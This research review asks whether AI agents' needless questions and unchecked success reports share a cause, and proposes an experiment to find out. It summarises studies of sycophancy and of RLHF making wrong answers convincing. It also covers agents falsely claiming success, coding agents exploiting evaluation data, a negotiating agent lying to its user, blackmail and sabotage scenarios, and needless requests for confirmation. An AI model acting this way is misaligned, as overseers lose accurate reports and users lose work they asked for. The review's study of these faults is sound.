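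The effort setting a developer selects also matters. Anthropic has found that Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before a task is complete and offers to continue, more often at low and medium effort. For the earlier Fable 5, higher effort often leads to excellent checking but can also lead to more deliberation than routine work requires, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. Developers can change this setting without retraining the model, so to find out what a reward taught a model, researchers need to compare versions with the same instructions and effort setting.

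## Could a tendency to please the user cause both?

A tendency to please the user could cause both over-asking and under-checking, but there is little evidence that it does. Training on people's preferences can make models more sycophantic. Researchers haven't shown that sycophancy also makes agents ask needless questions and report success without evidence, and some kinds of sycophancy seem to be controlled separately inside a model.

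According to the shared-approval argument, an agent may learn to do whatever seems likely to please its user, because preference training rewards replies that people like. Asking permission pleases people because it leaves the decision to them, and a report of success pleases them because it is good news. A check takes time, the user may never see it, and it may turn up a problem. The database agent could therefore ask about the old column even if it knows the developer wants to keep it, and skip the tests even if it knows its script might fail.

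Such an agent could skip useful checks even if it estimated uncertainty perfectly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an error loses 100 points, and a check loses 5 but removes 30% of errors. If the script has a 60% chance of working, the check saves 12 points on average, so it is worth making. But suppose training has taught the agent to avoid only the errors that users notice, and users notice a fifth of all errors. The check then saves only 2.4 points of approval on average, so the agent skips it.

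### Wouldn't training remove annoying questions?

Needless questions annoy people, so pressure to please users should remove them. It should remove them sooner than it removes false reports of success, because a developer notices an interruption at once but may give the agent a good rating and not discover until the next morning that a script is broken.

However, the person who rates a reply in training is often not the person the agent interrupted. A rater who reads one message in a transcript doesn't have to stop work, find the answer and wait for the agent to resume, so a question about the old column may just look careful to them.

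But a rater who sees only one message doesn't see the benefit of a question either. Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest that this is why models tend to answer instead of asking. Rating one message at a time therefore explains missed questions more easily than needless ones.

A tendency to please the user may still explain needless requests for confirmation. An agent that writes a script, explains it and ends with "Shall I run this?" gives the rater a nearly complete answer and shows respect. Training on raters' approval could then teach the same model to ask for confirmation too often and clarification too rarely. This is a conjecture, since Zhang and colleagues studied only clarifying questions.

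### Does preference training make models more sycophantic?

The early evidence came mostly from observing models after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reviews studies from 2022 onwards in which models often became more sycophantic after preference training. In one, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. But these studies didn't clearly show which part of training was responsible.

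Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a reward makes sycophancy more common. Let a be the share of a model's replies that agree with a user's false belief. With a small amount of training, this share changes by approximately

β × a × (1 − a) × (R₁ − R₀)

where β is the strength of the training, R₁ is the average reward for replies that agree and R₀ is the average reward for replies that correct the user. If a is 20%, β is 0.5 and agreeing earns 0.5 more than correcting, the share rises to about 24%. If correcting earns more, the share falls. If the model never agrees with the false belief in the first place, a is zero and nothing changes.

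To test how often replies that agree with the user score higher than correct ones, they took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

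The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the reward model scores highly.

The formula applies to any behaviour, including needless questions and unsupported claims of success. But each behaviour has its own difference in reward, so an agent trained on people's approval could learn the two faults as unrelated habits. That would count as separate pressures, even though both rewards came from approval. The shared-approval explanation holds only if the agent learned one general tendency that produces both faults.

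In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language model judges preferred sycophantic replies about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. A developer who replaces human raters with a model may therefore reward sycophancy more than people would.

People may punish frankness, though they don't always reward extra flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with three others, one told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic. Under repeated challenges to their answers, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

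About 400 people then used one of these versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Training on these ratings would discourage the model from becoming more frank, but would give it little reward for becoming more sycophantic.

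### Can approval make wrong answers more convincing?

A false report of success pleases the user only if the user believes it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had limited time to judge programs that models had written and models' answers to questions about long stories. RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted from 30% to 48%. It barely improved the models' accuracy.

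However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the stories at all, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. The programming task had similar but less severe cuts.

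Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story task with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the tests with people, so they couldn't show whether the new model's wrong answers were more convincing.

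The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is more relevant to agents whose users can't inspect the work, because those users, like the reward model, have to judge a report by how it sounds. But the repeated experiment suggests that training with a judge who lacks information doesn't always produce a model that exploits that lack.

### Do an assistant's questions make people check less?

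An assistant's questions may also affect how carefully people read the answer that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, while the other half got an answer straight away.

Each person received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them. For example, the user needed a lock installed within a week and had told the assistant they would install it themselves. The assistant respected that preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

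| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted the faulty passage | 57% | 66% |
| Later reported noticing the fault | 50% | 40% |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The differences in accepting the faulty passage and noticing the fault were not statistically significant, but the other four were. People who had answered questions were more willing to accept the whole answer, whether or not it was correct. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and 43% when it was elsewhere.

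People may have taken a question as a sign that the assistant had dealt with that part of the decision. Or they may have liked the answer better because it followed their preferences. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because people who replied to questions also got answers that matched their replies.

Feedback like this could reward questions and unchecked answers together. This is an inference, because Zheng and colleagues didn't train a model on people's responses. In this experiment, asking the two questions raised acceptance by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones. If a developer rewarded an assistant whenever a user accepted its answer unchanged, the assistant would get more reward by asking, even if it never checked its work.

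Correcting a fault would raise acceptance more, by about 22 to 24 points, but not every check finds one. If 40% of answers are faulty and a check removes 30% of those faults, checking raises acceptance by only about 3 points on average. If the developer deducts 5 points for each question or check, asking the two questions is still worthwhile but checking isn't. The assistant would then learn to ask and not to check, even if it judged its uncertainty correctly.

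But the questions in this experiment were useful, and people rated them about 8 out of 10. A question about something the user has already said might irritate them. The results suggest how approval could reward both asking and under-checking, but they aren't evidence that it rewards over-asking.

### Is sycophancy one tendency or several?

If one tendency to please causes both faults, weakening it should reduce both. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested three other behaviours this way: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. They used simple sums and facts that the model could get right, so ignorance couldn't explain its agreement with false claims. They steered the model as in the confidence experiment described earlier, this time adding or subtracting the average difference in activations between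 examples with and without one of the behaviours. They then counted how often each of the three behaviours occurred.

In Qwen3-30B, steering false agreement changed the rate at which the model agreed with false claims by an average of 17 percentage points across layers, while the larger change in the other two behaviours averaged only 1 point. The behaviours separated less cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed the rate of praise by 39 points and another behaviour by 8.

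Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test questions or reports of success. But if praise and false agreement have largely separate controls, we can't assume that deferential questions and pleasing reports share a control. The questions and reports could still have a common cause earlier in the process, such as the model's estimate of what the user wants.

People see different kinds of sycophancy as related. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) analysed ratings of chatbots and found three groups of traits: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Correlations between the groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, and a general factor accounted for part of what they had in common. However, traits can appear together in a chatbot without sharing a single cause inside the model.

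A model may also give in to a user because it is unsure, which can look like a wish to please. To separate these two causes, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times and measured how much each model's answers varied. They then suggested a different, wrong answer and let the model switch.

When a model had given the same answer every time, it still switched in 10% to 29% of cases on average, depending on the subject. When its answers had varied, it switched in 30% to 40% of cases. Doubt therefore made models easier to sway, but they often switched without any measured doubt. Some of that switching may not be sycophancy, because a model can give the same answer every time without being certain, and it may treat the user's suggestion as evidence.

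### What the explanation predicts

If a tendency to please the user causes both over-asking and under-checking, then on equally difficult tasks, an agent should ask more needless questions when the user seems to like being consulted, and make more unsupported claims of success when the user seems impatient for good news. It should do both less often when there is no user to please.

Even if a tendency to please the user causes both faults, they needn't increase together. If a user dislikes interruptions and wants a quick result, an agent with this tendency should ask fewer needless questions but make more unsupported claims. Misjudging uncertainty wouldn't by itself cause these changes if the task's difficulty and the available information stayed the same.

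Agents adjust their questions to the user. In the experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less than half as many questions when its instructions described the user as a busy executive rather than as someone waiting to answer. But an agent that correctly weighs the burden of an interruption would also ask a busy user fewer questions. To detect a tendency to please, researchers need to look at questions that aren't worth asking either user.

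There is less evidence about what agents do after they sense what a user wants. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) notes that earlier sycophancy studies scored what a model said but not the actions that followed. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), coding agents under stronger user pressure started exploiting the public evaluation data sooner. But telling them explicitly not to do this cut the share of runs with exploitation from 100% to 8%, so the agents may have been trying to follow instructions and not just to please the user.

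Pressure doesn't always make reports less accurate. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), prompts that hinted at the expected result left Claude Code's accuracy almost unchanged, at 94%, and raised Codex's from 62% to 74%, largely because Codex left far fewer tasks unfinished. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that telling models about an incentive reduced the average rate of distorted information from 36.7% to 32.5%, but emphasising a goal raised the rate more often than it lowered it. Incentives and goals aren't the same as a user's wishes, so these results don't rule out a tendency to please.

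*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) varied the user's involvement in negotiations. Agents misbehaved towards the user in 14.3% of episodes with an active user and 8.6% with one who always left the decision to the agent. Agents without a user couldn't, by definition, misbehave towards one, so the comparison can't show whether the user's presence made agents less honest in general. Some of the misbehaviour also wasn't an attempt to please the user. One agent pressed its user to accept a deal by falsely claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price.

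## Do the two faults rise and fall together?

There is little evidence that over-asking and under-checking rise and fall together. When nine models did the same web tasks, the ones that asked more questions tended to misreport fewer of their failures, but that pattern depends mostly on two models. A better test would change one behaviour and measure the other, but no published study seems to have done this.

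### What a shared cause would look like

If the two faults have one cause, we might expect models with more of one to have more of the other. When that cause is a shared estimate of uncertainty, this is true only if models differ mainly in discrimination. Poor discrimination can cause both faults, so improving it should reduce both.

If models differ mainly in overall confidence, those with more of one fault should have less of the other. A group of the underconfident and overconfident agents from the earlier example would show a perfect negative correlation between the faults, even though every agent used a single estimate for both decisions. A model with only one fault could therefore still be using a shared estimate.

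They are harder to reconcile with a general tendency to please. If all the models serve the same users, those with the strongest tendency to please should have more of both faults. A model with only one fault would need a further explanation, such as that its developer had heavily penalised false reports but not needless questions.

The separate-pressures explanation predicts that models with only one of the faults will be common, but the two faults could still be correlated. A developer who trains carefully against one fault probably trains carefully against the other, which would make both rarer in that developer's models.

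| What differs most between models | Expected correlation between the faults |
|---|---|
| Overall confidence | Negative |
| Discrimination | Positive |
| Eagerness to please | Positive |
| Separately trained habits | None in particular |
| The developer's general care in training | Positive |

So a positive correlation would fit all three explanations, and a negative one wouldn't rule out a shared estimate.

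### Nine models on the same web tasks

PersonaCUABench, the set of web tasks with simulated users described earlier, measures both asking and reporting for the same models. Li and colleagues give the share of runs with simulated users in which each model asked at least one question, and the share of its failures in which the final reply didn't match the outcome. They count a run as a failure if the model scored lower with a simulated user than it had with the original instruction. The last column shows how often each model asked a question when the instruction for an action task was already complete.

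| Model | Asked, information | Misreported, information | Asked, action | Misreported, action | Asked, complete action instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 58% | 40.3% | 38% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 49% | 22.9% | 22% | 8.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 60% | 16.7% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 36% | 2.8% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 43% | 27.1% | 32% | 13.9% |
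| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 60% | 6.4% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 12% | 53.5% | 14% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 54% | 31.2% | 39% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 24% | 49.3% | 6% | 27.8% |

The correlations below were calculated for this report from these published percentages. A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1, where one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises, to 1, where they rise together in a straight line. It is calculated by multiplying each model's difference from the average asking rate by its difference from the average misreporting rate, then adding up the products for all the models. That total is divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences.

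On information tasks, the average asking rate is 6.0% and the average misreporting rate is 44%. GPT-6 Astra is 17.0 points above the first and 32 points below the second, so its product is about −544. The nine products add up to −825.5. The squared distances add up to 415.2 for asking and 2,322 for misreporting, so

r = −825.5 / √(415.2 × 2,322) = −0.84

The table shows this result and two others, with and without the two models that asked most.

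| Comparison | All nine models | Without GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and misreporting, information tasks | −0.84 | 0.05 |
| Asking and misreporting, action tasks | −0.26 | 0.76 |
| Asking on complete instructions and misreporting, action tasks | −0.17 | 0.79 |

On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 contribute 80% of the total of −825.5. The other seven models all asked in fewer than 5% of their runs, so their rates of asking hardly differed. The correlation across all nine models is −0.84 when calculated from their percentages, but weakens to −0.56 when calculated from their ranks, which give extreme values less weight.

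On action tasks, removing the same two models changes the correlation from weakly negative (−0.26) to strongly positive (0.76). Nothing about either model's behavior justifies excluding it, so the second figure isn't more accurate than the first. But we can't conclude much about models in general from a result that changes sign when two models are removed. Even the near-zero correlation among seven models on information tasks is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.77.

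Comparing individual models is more informative. GPT-6 Astra asked 158 questions, more than any other model, and only 15% of them were about a requirement the user had left out. Yet it misreported only 12% of its failures on information tasks, the lowest rate of the nine models. Gemini 3.8 Flash never asked a question on those tasks and misreported 60% of its failures.

On action tasks with complete instructions, MiniMax M3 and GPT-6 Astra asked questions equally often, but MiniMax M3 misreported 38% of its action failures and GPT-6 Astra misreported 14%. This difference is hard to explain by a single general tendency to please, unless something else in GPT-6 Astra's training suppressed false reports.

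### Limits of the comparison

General capability could produce a negative correlation even if asking and reporting aren't directly linked. A stronger model might be better at noticing when a request is incomplete and when its own work has failed. The benchmark's scores offer little support for this, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 68% of requirements with the original instructions, against an average of 69%. But completing web tasks is only one kind of capability, and a model could be good at recognising failures without being good at avoiding them.

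The asking rates also mix useful questions with needless ones. Users left more out of their instructions on information tasks, so a model that asked more there may have been better at asking when it needed to. The column for complete instructions is a closer measure of over-asking, though some of those questions may have been sensible too. Misreporting is also not the same as under-checking.

Asking can also lower the misreporting rate by changing which runs count as failures. In 138 of the 343 action failures, the agent had correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft or a review, or wanted to finish the job in person. About 10% of these runs had a misleading final reply, compared with 37% of the other 205. Suppose two models both misreport 37% of their ordinary failures, but correct stops make up a quarter of the second model's counted failures and none of the first's. The second model's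 overall misreporting rate would then be about 30%, compared with 37% for the first.

The per-model rates on action tasks are imprecise too. Each model had about 38 action failures on average, so a single run could change its rate by nearly 3 points. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, judged whether each reply matched the outcome. It may have favoured GPT-6 Astra's replies because OpenAI also developed that model, and the published comparisons with human annotators don't cover this judgement.

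Results from two other benchmarks suggest that GPT-5.2 may also have over-asked without often misreporting. Pu and colleagues found more over-clarification in it than in any other model they tested. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failures on customer-service tasks and found that GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, the lowest rate of any model tested. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest, at 79%.

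But combining results from different benchmarks is risky, because how accurately agents report their results depends heavily on the task. In the same study, false success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on shop tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently. GPT-5.2 might have reported less accurately on the tasks that prompted its many questions.

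### Does better calibration change both?

Improving agents' confidence estimates would test the shared-uncertainty explanation. Researchers who have improved these estimates have generally then measured confidence or task success, and sometimes how often agents asked questions, but not how often they skipped checks.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents became more overconfident when they could search the web and less overconfident when they could run code. Search results can be noisy or ambiguous, whereas running code gives definite feedback. The paper also introduces calibration training for agents that use search. Its results concern how well agents' confidence matches their accuracy, so they don't show whether a better calibrated agent would ask fewer needless questions or run more useful checks.

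DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuning improved a model's choices about when to hand over a decision, but the model had no finished work to check. Matsnev's separate ratings come somewhat closer to testing both behaviours. They improved agents' decisions to ask on the household tasks without making the agents less overconfident about their work. We would expect this if agents estimate the two doubts separately, but Matsnev's instructions focused on unclear requests, so they may not have prompted agents to reconsider their work.

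### Does training an agent to ask change its reports?

Studies that train agents to ask clarifying questions usually measure whether the agents then succeed more often. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded a model for asking good ones. On a set of booking conversations, the model's success rate rose from 26% to 46%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44%, and the model's conversations became shorter.

A higher success rate could reduce the number of false reports without making the agent more honest about its failures. Suppose an agent falsely reports success in half of its failures. It would make 37 false reports per 100 tasks at a 26% success rate, and 27 at a 46% success rate. To find out whether training changed the agent's reporting, researchers would need to compare the share of failures it misreports before and after training.

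*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) divided the job between a "questioner", which finds out what the user wants, and a "drafter". On 25 shop tasks, training the questioner raised success and reduced follow-up turns. This design is useful for improving questions, but testing transfer requires the same model to ask and report. If the drafter writes the report, training the questioner can't directly change the report's honesty.

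After Zhao and colleagues trained a model to ask questions, it asked more needless ones but was less likely to answer before resolving the missing details. Over-asking increased while something resembling under-checking decreased. But the missing details concerned the request, so this doesn't show whether the model checked its own work more carefully.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who described their needs incompletely, to help agents serve such people better. As a side effect, some of the trained agents acted without asking for confirmation. The same training may therefore affect requests for clarification and requests for confirmation differently, and a researcher who counted all questions together could miss this.

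Li and colleagues could have tested the link directly when they required GPT-6 Astra to ask a question in every run, but their published results for those runs cover task completion, not misreporting. Comparing the final replies from those runs with replies from the ordinary runs would show whether requiring a question changes what the agent reports. But it wouldn't show whether the agent's own tendency to ask has the same cause as its false reports.

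### Does making an agent check change its questions?

Researchers can also start with checking. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent called BlackSwan, which states how a proposed action might be wrong and then looks for evidence. Looking for errors raised the task success rate by 5.6 percentage points when the agent had to write down its suspicions before testing them, but by only 0.1 points when it didn't have to.

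BlackSwan left 16 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD, another checking method. It also entered 39% fewer wrong values. In 53% of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks covered the application that contained the fault, compared with 11% of BlackSwan's.

The procedure made checks more effective without training to improve the agent's confidence. If it also reduced needless questions, that would suggest a link between the two faults, perhaps because looking for evidence resolves doubts the agent would otherwise take to the user. The reported improvements are in errors and the evidence gathered, so we don't know whether the agent's questions to users would change.

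Researchers could also look for a link during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Applying it to needless questions and unsupported reports of success could show whether the same part of a reward encourages both. That would be much stronger evidence than a correlation between finished models, which differ in many other ways.

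### How far does training carry over?

Without a direct test, we can look at how far other kinds of alignment training spread. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

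Training on scenarios close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Training on examples where the assistant gave careful advice about a user's ethical problem, but faced no dilemma itself, worked better. These examples were all chats, yet they improved the model's behaviour as an agent using tools. They also needed only about one twenty-eighth as much text to produce the same improvement on the main test.

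Other work by Anthropic researchers gives mixed evidence on how well alignment training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from training, in longer conversations and on larger models. These results don't show that reducing one failure also reduces a different one.

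None of this work measured both needless questions and skipped checks, so it is only indirect evidence about them, but it does affect how we should interpret a future experiment. If researchers trained an agent not to ask about things the user had already said, and its false reports stayed the same, the two faults might have separate causes. But the training might also have been too narrow to affect a shared cause. Broad training in good judgement, on the other hand, could reduce both faults even if each had developed separately.

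## What experiment would tell the explanations apart?

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to change one possible cause at a time and count needless questions and missing checks on the same tasks. In some versions, or arms, of the experiment proposed here, they would change the information an agent receives, and in others they would train copies of one model differently.

### The tasks

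The experiment uses 100 small software jobs, each written in four versions that combine a clear or ambiguous request with easy or error-prone work. In the customer database job, the clear request includes instructions for splitting three-part surnames, and the ambiguous one doesn't. In the easy versions, only one program uses the names. In the error-prone versions, a billing program also reads them in a way that agents often overlook.

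Every job comes with a test command that takes two minutes to run and detects most faults in the work. The tests must not reveal how the user wants the names split, and the user must not know whether the script works. Otherwise, the agent could learn the user's preference by running the tests, or find out whether the script works by asking the user.

Suppose that misunderstanding the request loses 100 points, as does faulty work, while a question loses 20 and a check 5. In a pilot, researchers run the model many times without letting it ask or check. They adjust the jobs until it understands about 98% of the clear requests and 50% of the ambiguous ones, and does about 98% of the easy work and 60% of the error-prone work correctly. If checking removes 90% of faults, the decision rule gives these best choices:

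| | Easy work | Error-prone work |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear request** | Neither ask nor check | Check only |
| **Ambiguous request** | Ask only | Ask and check |

The margins are wide, so the labels don't depend much on the exact penalties. A question about a clear request saves 2 points on average, so it would be needless even if the penalty for asking were only 5. A check on error-prone work saves 36 points.

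An agent can both over-ask and under-check when the request is clear but the work is error-prone, so the main comparison uses the 100 tasks of that kind. The other versions show whether the agent has become better at choosing when to ask and check or has just changed how often it does each.

The jobs should exclude decisions that a user might want a say in even when the agent is confident. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six models ethical dilemmas about driverless cars, the models handed over 68% to 98% of the decisions, and a hint about their likely accuracy made little difference. Agents might similarly ask for approval before making a change they can't reverse. Each job therefore runs on a copy of the data, and the instructions explain that the user can undo any change.

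### What to record

The software pauses each run at three points:

1. When the agent has read the request and the files, but before it can ask a question.
2. When it has finished a first version of the work, but before it can run the tests.
3. Just before it writes its final report.

At each point, researchers record two estimates. One is the probability that the agent has understood everything about the request that affects the result. The other is the probability that its work does, or will do, what the agent thinks was requested. The researchers also log every question the agent asks and every check it runs, then compare its final report with the log to find unverified claims and overclaims.

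Hidden tests check whether the first version and the finished work are correct. An ambiguous request needs a set of hidden tests for each plausible reading. If an agent guesses wrong about how to split surnames but writes a working script, it has misunderstood the request, but its estimate that the script works should still count as accurate.

The agent shouldn't give its estimates in the main run, because stating them could distract it from the work, as seemed to happen in Matsnev's experiments. Instead, the software can copy the conversation at each pause, ask the copy for the two numbers and then delete the copy.

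### Changing what the agent knows

Eight arms use the same model and tasks:

| Arm | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The request, files and tools |
| Request probability | How often it understood requests like this one in the pilot |
| Both probabilities | The request probability, and how often its work on jobs like this one was correct |
| Average probabilities | The average of each figure across all the tasks |
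| Costs | The points it loses for an error, a question and a check |
| Probabilities and costs | Both probabilities and all the costs |
| Eager user | Probabilities and costs, and a user who enjoys being consulted and is hoping for good news |
| No user | Probabilities and costs, but nobody reads its questions or its report |

Running 400 tasks in each arm takes 3,200 runs, about as many as Li and colleagues made for PersonaCUABench.

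Giving an agent accurate probabilities, like the hints about accuracy that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used, separates its estimates from its willingness to act on them. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) showed that this can change how an agent checks. In its simplest task, one of three boxes held a prize. The model, Qwen3-8B, could open a box, which reduced the prize, or commit to one. It was always told how much opening a box would reduce the prize. It followed the best strategy in 23% of games without each box's probability of holding the prize, and in 94% with it. When the model couldn't reason first, the probabilities raised this only from 11% to 20%, so the agents in the proposed experiment should be able to reason.

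Counting checks alone can miss such an improvement. In a second task, the same model could look up the answer to a factual question at a cost. When it was given an estimate of its own chance of being right, the share of questions it looked up rose only slightly, from 61% to 65%, but it now looked up more answers when the cost was low and fewer when it was high.

The average probabilities are 74% for understanding the request and 79% for doing the work correctly. Like the flat agent's estimates, they are well calibrated but don't distinguish between tasks, so an agent that believed them and weighed the tradeoffs correctly would ask and check every time. Comparing this arm with the one that gives both probabilities for each task shows whether better discrimination matters beyond the effect of mentioning a number.

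Telling the agent only the probability that it has understood the request can show whether it confuses uncertainty about the request with uncertainty about its work. If it uses one estimate for both, a very high probability could also make it too confident in its work, so it would skip more checks. If it uses separate estimates, only how often it asks questions should change.

In the eager-user arm, the user writes that she enjoys being consulted and hopes to hear today that the change worked. The instructions repeat that each question loses 20 points, so the best choices don't change. In the arm with no user, a reference service answers questions correctly and a program collects the finished work. Comparing these two arms with the arm that gives probabilities and point losses tests whether a wish to please affects the agent's choices.

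Users may well reward the behaviour this arm is designed to detect. In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues looked at failed action tasks where the user hadn't asked the agent to stop. The simulated users gave an average rating of 3.47 out of 5 when the agent misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it didn't.

### Training copies of one model

Training arms can change an agent's estimates or habits without giving it any extra information during the test. They need an open-weight model and four copies of it:

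- The calibration copy states its two estimates on each training task and earns more reward the closer they are to the outcomes. It has no chance to ask or check.
- The asking copy learns to ask about ambiguous requests and go ahead on clear ones. Each run ends before there is any work to check.
- The checking copy starts with a clear request and a finished script, and learns when to run the tests. It can't ask questions.
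- The control copy gets the same amount of training on the same jobs, but its reward depends on something unrelated, such as the layout of its files.

All four copies then do the 400 test tasks with the baseline instructions. The training jobs should come from a different area, such as spreadsheets, so that the copies can't succeed by memorising which databases cause trouble.

Researchers must confirm that each copy learned what it was meant to learn. The calibration copy should have a higher AUROC as well as a lower calibration error. Detecting a rise in AUROC takes many tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex on 100 tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 0.70. With 400 tasks, the interval would be about half as wide.

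The checking copy might learn to check everything. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to read data files whose format it didn't know, with a penalty for each test of the format and each attempt to run its code. The trained model always tested before running any code, even when the penalties favored running the code without testing. A copy that also received probabilities for each format adapted to the penalties. An agent that always tests would miss no checks, so researchers also need to count its needless checks on easy work.

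### How psychologists have studied this in people

People's ability to judge their own accuracy seems to be partly general across tasks. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 people four tasks, such as remembering word pairs and judging which circle had more dots, and asked how confident they were after each answer. The researchers measured average confidence separately from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and adjusted this ability for how well each person did the task. It correlated across tasks at between 0.28 and 0.69, though the lowest figure was compatible with zero. A comparison across many AI models would need a similar adjustment for capability. It should also compare each model's behaviour with the best strategy for that model. In *Intention offloading*, Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024) found that people's confidence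 in visual tasks was related to how often they set reminders in a memory task, but not to whether they set more than was best for them. The evidence from training is mixed. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, feedback on people's confidence in a visual task also improved their confidence judgements in a memory task. But when Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2021) rewarded every session and matched the instructions to the rewards in *Metacognitive Improvement*, they found moderate evidence that such training had no effect. Differences in reward or instructions could also mislead researchers when they compare the four trained copies.

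### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for tasks where the request is clear but the work is error-prone. It compares the eager-user and no-user arms with the arm that gives probabilities and costs, the trained copies with the control copy, and all other arms with the baseline. "Both" means needless questions and missing checks. The last column assumes that poor estimates and a wish to please each contribute to both faults.

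| Arm | Shared uncertainty | Separate pressures | Shared approval | Mixed causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request probability | Questions fall; missing checks may rise | Little change | Little change | Questions fall somewhat |
| Both probabilities | Both fall | Little change | Little change | Both fall somewhat |
| Average probabilities | Questions rise; missing checks fall | Little change | Little change | Small changes in the same directions |
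| Costs | Little change | Either may fall | Both may fall | Both may fall somewhat |
| Probabilities and costs | Much like both probabilities | Much like costs | Much like costs | Both fall further than with either alone |
| Eager user | No change | One may rise | Both rise | Both rise |
| No user | No change | One may fall | Both fall | Both fall |
| Calibration training | Both fall | Little change | Little change | Both fall somewhat |
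| Asking training | Missing checks may fall too | Only questions fall | Missing checks may fall too | Missing checks may fall too |
| Checking training | Questions may fall too | Only missing checks fall | Questions may fall too | Questions may fall too |

No single row can settle which explanation is right. Telling the agent the costs could reduce its faults under either separate pressures or shared approval, because both explanations allow the agent to weigh questions and checks wrongly. The eager-user arm helps to separate these two explanations. If the agent makes almost no faults once it has the probabilities and costs, removing the user can't reduce them much further, so only the eager-user arm will be informative.

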